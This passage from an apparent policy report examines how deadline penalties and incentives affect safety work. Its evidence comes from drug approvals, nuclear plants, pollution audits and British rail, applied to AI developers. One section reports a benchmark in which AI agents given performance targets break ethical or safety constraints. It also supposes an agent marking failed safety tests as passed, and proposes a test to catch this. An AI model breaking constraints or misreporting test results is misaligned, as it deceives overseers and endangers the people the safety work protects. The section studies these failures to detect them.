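The second explanation is that the fine changed which social norm parents followed. Without a fine, the teacher who waits is doing them a favour, and they feel they shouldn't abuse it. The fine turns her time into a service with a price, and they feel free to buy as much of it as they like. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", which they admit may not look tidy. They could not rule out either explanation with their data.

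They support the second one with another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee. Those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. In at least some settings, attaching a small sum to a task seems to weaken the reasons people already had for doing it well. The small model leaves out this effect, because the developer's own stake in safety stays the same whatever the contract pays for.

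The day-care result suggests that a modest delay penalty could make an AI supplier more willing to deliver late. If the contract only promises delivery by 1 June, a supplier that misses the date may fear a lawsuit or the loss of the customer. If the contract instead charges $10,000 a day up to a cap, and the customer can demand nothing else, the supplier knows what three more weeks of testing will cost. But a modest fine for skipping a safety evaluation could also become the price of skipping it. A safety gate avoids this as long as nobody can pay to bypass it.

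Both implications rest on a small fine at ten centres in one city. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to replicate the study by describing the situation to people recruited online and asking how they would behave. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and did not change their moral view of it. People may be poor judges of what they would actually do, so this does not overturn the field result, but it is a reason not to assume that a fine will usually backfire. Companies negotiating a contract worth millions also have lawyers to work out the consequences of lateness in advance, so they have less to learn from a penalty clause.

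### Penalties and bonuses worth the same amount

A contract can frame the same incentive as either a penalty or a bonus. It might offer a developer $10 million with a $1 million penalty for finishing late, or $9 million with a $1 million bonus for finishing on time. Both versions pay $10 million for on-time work and $9 million for late work. Many psychologists and economists believe that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If companies do too, the penalty version should put more pressure on the developer to work quickly.

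Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested the idea at 294 car dealerships. Some dealers, chosen at random, received their sales bonus in advance and had to return it if they missed the target, while the others received it afterwards. The amounts at stake were the same for both groups.

Paying in advance seems to have reduced sales. An earlier working paper by Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) put the fall at 5%, or $45 million of revenue over four months. The published version calls the analysis "somewhat statistically imprecise", so the exact size is doubtful. According to WashU Olin's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024), the manufacturer originally wanted to use the scheme at all its dealers, but the researchers persuaded it to run an experiment first. They estimated that using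 the scheme at every dealer would have cost the manufacturer more than $1 billion a year.

One reason Pierce and colleagues give is that the threat of losing the money can strengthen the incentive to game the target, meaning to hit it without serving its purpose. An AI developer could game a launch deadline by releasing a product with half its features switched off, or by counting a release to ten customers as a commercial launch. Neither would necessarily be bad for safety, and the small release might even be a sensible test.

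The wider evidence suggests that framing an incentive as a loss matters much less in workplaces than in laboratories. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that this framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but by only 0.02 in the field. It also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results.

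As the first section explained, a lawyer can often redraft a penalty as a price adjustment or a bonus to avoid the courts' rule against penalties. On this evidence, the redrafting would probably do little to relieve the pressure on the people doing the work. But these experiments measured sales and output, and a change of framing could in principle affect how carefully people work without affecting either.

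### Who pays the inspector

Outside evaluators might keep deadline pressure from weakening safety testing, but an evaluator that the developer chooses and pays may have an incentive to find nothing wrong. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's water and air pollution. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about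 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
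- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules to check the usual audits. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly below the limit clears the plant without looking suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely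 reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms joining the scheme. Higher pay alone does not explain it either. The researchers estimate that an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one.

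Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, since most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

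Of the experiments here, the Gujarat trial comes closest to linking an incentive to a decision and then to harm. The new payment rules made auditors' reports more truthful, which led some plants to pollute less. That reduction depended on a regulator that was willing to act. Better evaluations of AI systems might likewise have little effect if developers faced no consequences for bad results.

The trial can't show which of the four rules had an effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this rule mattered. But it began for every plant in the scheme at the same time, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. The package also didn't end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the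 colleges found 14% there. About 30% of plants under each system filed no audit. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

A backcheck is easy to interpret when two teams can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. A second evaluator can similarly rerun automated AI tests on the same version of the model. Red-teaming is harder to check, because if a second team gets past a safeguard that stopped the first, the first may not have tried hard enough or the second may have been lucky. Independent pay also doesn't give testers more time before a launch, a deadline the Gujarat auditors did not face.

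### AI agents with performance targets

In recent experiments, the worker under pressure is an AI system. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios set in simulated workplaces. In each one, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks of several steps) is given a key performance indicator to achieve and ethical, legal or safety constraints to respect. The benchmark records whether the agent breaks those constraints.

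Every scenario comes in two versions. In an invented example, an agent schedules lorries for a freight company whose drivers must take rest breaks. In the "mandated" version, its instructions would require 98% of deliveries to arrive on time. In the "incentivized" version, it would be under pressure to deliver on time but would have no order to reach 98%. If the agent cancels the breaks in the mandated version, it may be following its instructions too literally, whereas in the incentivized version the decision is more clearly its own.

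Li and colleagues tested 12 leading models and found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, with most models at 25% or more. The scenarios were designed to bring a target into conflict with a constraint, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would break rules in an ordinary week. They also don't measure how much the targets contributed. A model might break some of the same rules through carelessness, and separating the two causes would require a comparison with the same tasks without the pressure.

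The simulated company is a poor substitute for a real one, even though nobody can randomly assign penalties to a hundred AI developers. All 12 models faced the same scenarios, yet at least one never broke a constraint and another did so most of the time. This difference must come largely from how their developers built and trained them, whereas a company's response to a delay penalty depends on other things, such as its cash reserves, its exposure to lawsuits and what its managers stand to lose.

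It is also unclear whether describing rewards to a model affects it the way money affects a company. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and varied how the prompt described the incentives. The wording had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded (p = 0.62). Giving them more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su counts something as an incentive only if it depends on verified results and changes what the agent can do or what it gets, so a bonus that exists only in a prompt does not qualify. Because Su measured success and not rule-breaking, this result does not contradict Li and colleagues. Their models may have been following the emphasis of their instructions without responding to any reward.

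People in a real company can also object, resign or call a regulator, and they face the consequences of what the company does. An engineer who signs off an untested system may have to explain it in court. A model in a simulation faces no such consequences and may treat the scenario as an exercise. Real companies could therefore be more careful than the models, or they could be less careful because they actually lose money when they are late.

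The results matter more directly to a developer that uses AI agents for some of its safety testing. If it tells an agent to complete 500 tests by Friday, the agent might mark failed tests as passed or drop the slow ones without reporting it. Before relying on the agent, the developer could check for this by giving it a batch of tests with known faults and a deadline too short to finish them honestly.

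## Statistical studies of drug approval and nuclear power

Public records from two industries show what happened to safety after organisations' incentives for speed or output changed. In 1992, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. From the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed to owners who sold their electricity at market prices. Neither change was random, so studies of them can't isolate causes as cleanly as an experiment can. The studies found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, but that the reactors produced more electricity with no measured loss of safety.

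### The FDA's deadlines

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States, and its application can run to 100,000 pages. Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for its review, and critics complained for years that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers in exchange for faster decisions.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the FDA's goals for review times. By 1997, the FDA had to act on 90% of priority applications within 6 months and 90% of standard ones within 12. (Priority drugs are those that would significantly improve on existing treatments or that treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative.) When Congress renewed the Act in 1997, it cut the standard limit to 10 months, which the FDA had to meet for 90% of standard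 applications by 2002. The FDA could act on an application without approving it, so a reviewer with doubts could still meet the deadline by sending the application back to the company.

The FDA paid no financial penalty for an individual late review. But the fee programme expired every five years, and according to Carpenter and colleagues, Congress would not renew it if the agency missed its goals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) puts the amount at risk at tens of millions of dollars. The fees paid for staff and helped the FDA's drug review centre grow from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so many people could have lost their jobs if the agency had missed its goals.

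The goals gave the FDA a strong reason to finish a standard review in its twelfth month and a much weaker one to finish it in the thirteenth. A review that missed its deadline couldn't count towards the 90%, however late it was. If the goals affected the FDA's behaviour, approvals should have clustered before the deadline and dropped after it.

### Drugs approved in the last two months

Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals bunched up in this way, and that the bunched drugs later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the findings in a letter to the journal. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) lists that letter, and a 2017 study that shared two authors with the letter, as evidence against the robustness of the 2008 results. The 2012 paper covers a longer period.

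In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals of drugs with new active ingredients between 1950 and 2008. Their model compares drugs that have been under review for the same length of time and adjusts for FDA staffing, submission year and the identity of the largest companies. The table shows some of their results for standard drugs. A figure of 2 means drugs still under review in that month won approval at twice the rate of drugs at the same stage before the Act.

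| Month of review | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Under the 12-month deadline, the approval rate jumped in month 12. After Congress moved the deadline, the biggest jump came in month 10. It is hard to think of another explanation for the two-month shift, so this is good evidence that the deadline changed when the FDA made its decisions.

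The pattern after the deadline is less clear. Under the 10-month limit, approvals were also unusually fast in month 13, and the fall from month 10 to months 11 and 12 could be due to chance. For priority drugs, which had a 6-month limit, the figure rose from 2.1 in month 4 to 17.5 in month 6, but stayed high in month 7, at 11.1, before falling to 1.5 in month 8. The Act seems to have sped up some late reviews too.

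Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They compared those the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline with those it approved at any other time under the Act. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same condition, the company's experience and the year. The odds of a new black-box warning (a prominent label notice of a serious danger) were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. Their manufacturers were more likely to discontinue a dosage form, but that difference was not statistically significant.

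Withdrawals and new warnings are rare, so these multiples are very imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Odds ratios also slightly exaggerate the difference in probability. If 5% of other drugs received a new warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of near-deadline drugs did.

Deadlines are most likely to harm the work done at the end of a review, such as writing the label that tells doctors about doses and dangers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and both the staff and the inspectors worried that the agency was rushing labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that once the FDA had deadlines, it was less likely to consult an outside advisory committee before approving a drug. Under the deadlines, near-deadline drugs went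 to a committee less often than other drugs, although this result was statistically significant in only one of their two models. At the end of a drug review, as in the last two weeks before an AI launch, doing more safety work probably means finishing later.

None of this proves that hurry caused the safety problems. Doubtful drugs may take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline, while simpler ones are approved early. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs, including some that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the Act. The near-deadline drugs still did worse. But matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can observe, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the influence of others.

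Not every fast approval is evidence about the effect of deadlines. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs on the FDA's expedited pathways more often need safety action later. One of these pathways, accelerated approval, lets a company rely on early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, so those drugs reach the market sooner and with less evidence. A deadline reduces the time for reviewing the evidence, but not the amount of evidence.

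### Why the overall rate of warnings may not have changed

Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs from before and after the 1992 Act and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. Their data covered all drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted between May 1981 and February 2006 and later marketed. They concluded that the evidence did not support critics who said that faster reviews had made drugs less safe. (One of them, Clark Nardinelli, also signed the 2008 letter.)

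This result can be right even if near-deadline drugs are more dangerous. Begosh and colleagues measured the effect of everything that changed with the Act, including the money for more reviewers. Extra reviewers could have made most drugs safer while the deadline made a minority less safe.

Suppose that 8% of drugs received a warning before the Act. After the Act, 30% of approvals come just before the deadline, and 16% of those drugs receive a warning. If extra staff bring the rate for all other drugs down to 4.6%, the overall rate is still 8%. If the other drugs stay at 8%, the overall rate rises to 10.4%, but the increase would be hard to detect. With 300 drugs in each period, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a third of the time.

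A third possibility is that the deadline does no harm. Before the Act, the FDA might have approved its most doubtful drugs at any point between 12 and 30 months, and it might now approve the same drugs in month 12. The near-deadline group would then look worse than every comparison group, including drugs approved in month 12 before the Act, but patients would be taking the same drugs as before, only sooner. The complaints about rushed labels and the drop in committee reviews suggest that this doesn't explain all of the difference, but they don't show how much it does explain.

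Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult to interpret because detection of side effects has improved and newer drugs have had less time to receive a warning. These differences could shift the measured rate in opposite directions. Comparing drugs from the same period largely avoids this problem, so the near-deadline studies are better evidence about deadlines, though the before-and-after study is more useful for judging the Act as a whole.

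Neither kind of study counts the patients who benefited from getting a drug earlier. Carpenter and colleagues say that even if their results are right, the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### Rushing when no money is at stake

Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates that carry no formal penalty. They studied 3,312 US approvals from between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged in the last third of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the three Asian countries. Approvals did not rise before either holiday in places that don't celebrate it.

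As far as Cohen and colleagues know, none of these regulators had to approve a set number of drugs by the end of the year. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September, so if it were trying to impress Congress, approvals should have surged that month. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a new period begins.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is clearly statistically significant, but the American one falls just short of the usual threshold. December drugs did even worse in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals. Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were saving difficult drugs for December and found that December drugs were no more novel than others. They also found no sign that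 companies timed risky applications to fall due then.

A report of an adverse effect records a suspicion that the drug caused it, and popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them. The US results hold after adjusting for the size of each drug's market, which helps correct for popularity but doesn't show that the drugs caused the reported effects. Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. They count extra reports of deaths as deaths that a more careful review would have prevented, so their estimate is best read as a rough indication that the number could be large.

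If reviewers hurry before Christmas with nothing to gain, removing a delay penalty from a contract may not stop people from hurrying before a launch date. An investigator who finds careless work just before a contractual deadline also can't assume that the penalty caused it. The move from month 12 to month 10 is stronger evidence than bunching alone, because the behaviour changed when the formal rule did.

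### Reactors that earn more by staying open

For most of their history, America's nuclear reactors belonged to regulated utilities, which could charge enough to cover their costs and earn a return on their investment, so a breakdown did them limited financial harm. Independent producers, which bought about half of the reactors, earn money only from the electricity they sell.

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so once it is built, almost every extra hour of operation makes money. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour. If stopping it saves only $10 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs the owner $30 × 1,000 × 24 = $720,000 in lost profit. A 30-day shutdown costs $21.6 million, not counting repairs.

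The owner therefore has a good reason to maintain the plant and prevent breakdowns, but also a reason not to stop a working reactor to investigate a strange noise. Economic theory alone doesn't determine which will matter more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator, cited evidence that efficient, well-run plants are also the safest, but thought that too much short-term cost-cutting could damage safety later. Some public-interest groups warned, in comments that the NRC (1997) summarised, that owners would cut corners and put off investment.

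### What happened after the sales

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold and left the regulated system with the change at reactors that stayed in it. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect every reactor. For example, if unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be 0.2 fewer events a year.

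Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Writing for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) lists four measures that got better:

- "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

The estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, but they are striking given that the reactors were also running more. Other economists found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, which should have created more opportunities for unsafe events. Hausman hypothesizes that the new owners improved management and maintenance because shutdowns had become so expensive. Her data cover the change in incentives and the safety record, but not the owners' decisions that would link the two.

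Initiating events also interrupt production, so a profit-seeking owner wants to avoid them anyway. A fall in such events is weak evidence about faults that don't interrupt production, such as a faulty backup pump needed only in a major accident. This objection applies less to the other three measures.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the initiating events and corrected several problems they saw in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008.

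This is a serious problem for the claim that market incentives made reactors safer. The median sale took place in 2001, so better maintenance should have shown up well before 2008. An effect that depends on two years that late could easily be a coincidence. But Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and their criticism concerns initiating events, not fires or radiation exposure. The more cautious conclusion is that a strong reward for output did no visible harm to safety.

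Even that conclusion has conditions, most of which Hausman states herself. Her explanation relies on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep a dangerous reactor running and lose nothing until it failed. The data also can't measure the risk of a catastrophe. Because the law limits what an owner would have to pay for one, the owner's potential losses are too small a deterrent.

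Hausman also warns that the result may not hold for a plant that is about to close permanently. Suppose a $30 million repair would remove a 10% yearly chance of a year-long shutdown. On the invented figures above, such a shutdown would cost the owner about $263 million, so the repair is worth about $26 million a year. The owner should pay for it if the plant has ten years of operation left, but with only one year left, the repair costs more than it saves.

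### Millstone and the trouble with targets

The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows that an owner can neglect safety even when a shutdown would be very expensive. By the spring of 1996 all three of its reactors were out of service, and the NRC would not let them restart until their owner, Northeast Utilities, had dealt with its safety problems. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the third never reopened. Northeast Utilities was still a regulated company, but it had been cutting costs to prepare for competition.

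At $720,000 a day, a two-year shutdown would cost the owner of a single reactor more than $500 million. A loss that large should deter managers from skimping on maintenance, but only if they expect to bear it. Maintenance cuts save money in the current year, while the neglect may not close a plant for several years. Managers may also have doubted that the regulator would ever act.

Millstone also illustrates a difficulty for studies of ownership. Another company bought the plant in 2001, after its worst period had ended. A reactor sold after a very bad period will probably improve under any owner, and in a difference-in-differences study this recovery can look like an effect of the sale.

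Before the sales, some states had tried to make regulated utilities run their reactors better by setting output targets, usually for capacity factor, which is actual output as a share of the most the reactor could produce. These schemes are the closest that nuclear power comes to a delay penalty. The NRC objected to two common features: short measuring periods and sharp thresholds, where a utility that narrowly missed its target had to bear much or all of the cost of replacement power. In a draft policy statement, it also objected to the lack of a "null zone" around the target where the utility would neither gain nor lose.

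Suppose the target is 70% for the year, and a reactor has run at full power for 6,100 of the year's 8,760 hours, with two days to go. It needs another 32 hours to reach 70%. Operators notice a pump vibrating, and inspecting it would mean shutting down for both days. If the penalty for any shortfall is $5 million, the utility would pay the full amount for stopping now. If it had stopped for two days in March, it might have lost only the power from those days, because the reactor would have had time to catch up. With a null zone that extended down to 65%, the inspection would bring no penalty even in December.

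A longer measuring period makes such a situation less likely. Two days are nearly 7% of a month but less than 0.2% of three years, so a short inspection would seldom decide whether the utility met a three-year target.

According to the NRC, most of the state commissions that commented said that rational incentive programmes did not harm safety, and many said that their own schemes had none of the features that worried the NRC. Many utilities wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes or parts of them. Both sides had an interest in their answers, since the commissions had designed the penalties and the utilities had to pay them. The NRC's objections were a prediction about how utilities would behave, not a finding that any utility had kept an unsafe reactor running to meet a target.

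### Losses now and harm later

A missed FDA deadline is immediately visible and may hurt the agency's budget, while the harm from approving a dangerous drug may take years to emerge and falls mostly on patients. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expected deadlines to affect the quality of the FDA's decisions. They argue that budget cuts are a certain and quick punishment, while the damage to an agency's reputation from a bad decision is uncertain, slow and hard to measure. A reactor owner, by contrast, starts losing money on the day of a breakdown.

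The difference can be large even when the harm is the same size. Suppose a company can save $1 million by skipping some safety work, at a 5% risk of causing a $21.6 million loss. If the loss is a reactor shutdown next month, the company bears all of it, so the expected cost is $1.08 million and the company does the work. If the loss instead appears seven years later and the company bears only 20% of it, the expected cost at a 10% interest rate is worth about $110,000 today, so the company skips the work.

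*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of nuclear licensing, found that reactors whose operating licences had taken longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer events a month. If that relationship held over a wide range, a review twice as long would be associated with about 24% fewer events. Newer or better-designed reactors might have had both longer reviews and fewer problems, though the result held up under many controls. As with drugs, the benefits of a slower review appeared only after the review had ended.

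The worst nuclear accidents also resemble harmful drugs more than they resemble ordinary breakdowns. They are rare and injure outsiders, and the owner would pay only part of the cost. Hausman's results are therefore most reassuring about ordinary breakdowns, which reactor owners already had the best reasons to prevent. An AI company's outages resemble those breakdowns, while misuse of its models is more like the harm from a dangerous drug.

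## Delay payments on Britain's railways

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's tracks, loses money when it slows trains down, much as a reactor's owner does during a shutdown, because it has to pay train operators for delays under its contracts with them. An engineer who finds a crack in a rail may want to limit trains to 20 miles an hour until the rail is replaced, but Network Rail then has to pay for the delays this causes. Researchers have asked railway managers and staff how much these payments matter to them, so there is some evidence about their decisions as well as their incentives.

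### From a late train to a payment

Schedule 8 is the part of each contract that covers unplanned disruption. To calculate payments, Network Rail and the operators first record the cause of each delay, which staff called delay attributors accept or dispute. Minutes lost to a broken signal count against Network Rail, and those lost to a missing driver count against the operator. Clark (2021), in *More clarity needed over rail contract incentives, says ORR*, reported that a government plan had criticised the industry for employing almost 400 attributors full time. Even so, attributors don't investigate the smallest delays. One manager told the consultancy SYSTRA that Network Rail pays for about 80% of these without knowing the cause.

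The contract measures lateness at monitoring points, usually four or five along a route. Each point counts in proportion to the number of passengers who get off there or at the stations just before it, so a delay at a large terminus counts more than one at a village stop.

The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), then works out the value of a minute of lateness. For each journey passengers make, such as Leeds to London, it multiplies ticket revenue by the share of revenue that an extra minute of lateness is likely to cost. It adds up these amounts to get the rate for the whole group of services.

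Suppose passengers on one group of services spend £200,000 a day on tickets, and each extra minute of average lateness would eventually put off 1% of that spending. The rate is then £2,000 a day for each minute, or £56,000 over the 28 days of a payment period. The trains run 4.5 minutes late on average, and the attributors assign 3 of those minutes to Network Rail and 1.5 to the operator. With an invented rate for the operator, the payments are:

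| | Network Rail | Train operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average lateness | 3.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Benchmark | 2.2 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Difference | 0.8 worse | 0.2 better |
| Rate per minute | £56,000 | £10,000 |
| Result | pays £44,800 | receives £2,000 |

Network Rail pays both sums to the operator, £46,800 in total. The operator has its own rate because a late train often holds up other companies' trains behind it. The company at fault pays Network Rail, which pays the companies whose trains were delayed. ORR sets the rates so that Network Rail should break even on these transfers if everyone performs as expected.

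When Network Rail beats its benchmark, the operator should sell more tickets than it expected, so it can afford to pay a bonus. ORR sets the benchmarks largely from past performance. The payments should come to zero if performance matches expectations, but in practice they have been far from it. A senior Network Rail manager put the cost of Schedule 8 at £1 billion over the five years to 2019, in an interview for ORR's *Regulation and incentivisation of the rail infrastructure manager in a changing industry* (2020), a study by the consultancy Steer.

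If the engineer's speed restriction adds 0.3 minutes to average lateness for 28 days, it costs Network Rail £16,800 for this group of services. If Network Rail were beating its benchmark, it would lose the same amount in bonus. On a main line with ten such groups, the total would be £168,000.

Once the engineer finds the crack, safety and punctuality therefore conflict. Six months earlier, regular inspection and early repair would probably have served both by avoiding the restriction and its cost. Schedule 8 also rewards that earlier work, provided maintenance planners expect somebody to slow the trains if they neglect it.

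### Planned closures

Engineers often need to close a line to repair it, and Schedule 4 compensates operators for these planned closures. Under the rules described in Steer Davies Gleave's *Reduction in Schedule 4 and Schedule 8 payment rates* (2012), the method depended on how long the closure lasted:

- For less than 60 hours, a formula covered lost fares and the cost of replacement buses.
- For 60 to 120 hours, the formula still applied, but the operator could try to show that it had further costs.
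- For more than 120 hours, the two sides could negotiate both the lost fares and the costs.

Advance notice lowers the charge. The formula starts from the Schedule 8 rate and reduces it when Network Rail gives long notice, on the grounds that a closure passengers know about is less likely to put them off the railway in the long run. A manager told SYSTRA that Network Rail pays slightly less even if it announces a closure only the night before, because an announcement by 10 p.m. means it pays under Schedule 4 instead of Schedule 8.

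This makes routine maintenance cheaper, but it helps little with a crack that an engineer finds this afternoon. Suppose closing the line would cost £100,000 tonight or £60,000 with twelve weeks' notice. Waiting saves £40,000 if trains keep running over the crack at full speed. If the engineer restricts their speed in the meantime, at a cost of £5,000 a week, the delay payments come to £60,000, so it is cheaper to close the line tonight. A compulsory speed restriction therefore works like a safety gate, because without it the same payments can reward a dangerous wait instead of a quick repair.

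The discount for notice may encourage Network Rail to reserve too much time for engineering, whereas the usual worry is that it will reserve too little. In Steer's study for ORR, Transport Scotland, which funds the Scottish railway, complained that Network Rail booked too many disruptive closures too far in advance.

### Do the payments reach the people who decide?

In 2012, ORR was considering whether to cut the Schedule 4 and 8 rates by 10% or 25%. Steer Davies Gleave interviewed train operators, Network Rail and the Department for Transport, and found a consensus that the cuts would hardly change behaviour. They thought regulatory targets, reputation and the fear of losing business mattered more than the payments. In its planning, Network Rail did not use the level of Schedule 8 payments to decide how punctual to be, although the payments could affect which improvement schemes it chose.

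The operators had a stake in the outcome, since Network Rail was paying them more than it received from them at the time, and a cut would have left them less protected against its delays. The question was also narrow, because people who would ignore a 25% cut in a charge might still respond if the charge were removed.

In a 2020 study for ORR, Steer looked more broadly at what motivates people at Network Rail. It rated the influence of Schedules 4 and 8 on managers as moderate for running the network and weak for looking after the track and other assets. For other staff, it rated the influence as weak in both areas. It gave the schedules no rating for safety, where it found the main motives were a strong safety culture and the threat of serious sanctions, including criminal prosecution. One contributor from Network Rail's regulation and finance teams said staff on the ground did not understand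 or care about regulatory incentives.

Bonuses help explain why the payments have less influence at lower levels of the organisation. Managers could earn between 10% and 100% of their salary in performance-related pay, but operational staff had a target award of £750 and a maximum of £1,500. Even for managers, punctuality was one measure among many. In the scheme for regional managers, the national punctuality measure determined about 3.4% of the award, and two national safety measures determined 4.5%. Regional measures, which varied from place to place, counted for much more.

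Senior managers responsible for engineering closures had a more direct stake in the money, because their personal scorecards included Schedule 4 payments, overruns and the effect on passengers. The one Steer interviewed employed a full-time analyst to forecast the payments. The person in charge of a closure on the night also works under tight time limits, but someone else supervises the engineering. This division of labour resembles one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies and leaves the person in charge free to concentrate on safety and on avoiding disruption.

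Both Network Rail and ORR's safety inspectors thought that staff responsible for safety could be too averse to risk, but they disagreed about why. Network Rail blamed constant threats of enforcement, while the inspectors thought that cautious staff put off improvements until someone threatened them. Neither complaint suggests that Network Rail routinely sacrificed safety for punctuality, though both come from people with a reputation to protect.

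Much of Steer's evidence comes from managers describing what motivates their staff, which is a weakness because crediting pride in the railway sounds better than crediting bonuses. The pandemic also limited contact with train operators, so Steer filled some of the gap by talking to its own employees who had worked in train operations.

SYSTRA carried out the interviews and a survey for ORR's *Review of Rail Performance Incentives* (2020). It spoke to more than 50 people in 38 interviews, 20 of them with passenger train companies and only 6 with organisations that manage track. Survey respondents scored from 0 to 10 how much various factors influenced their decisions about train performance. Pride in their work and "doing the right thing" averaged 9.2, the financial implications for their organisation 6.9, and their own performance-related pay 3.1.

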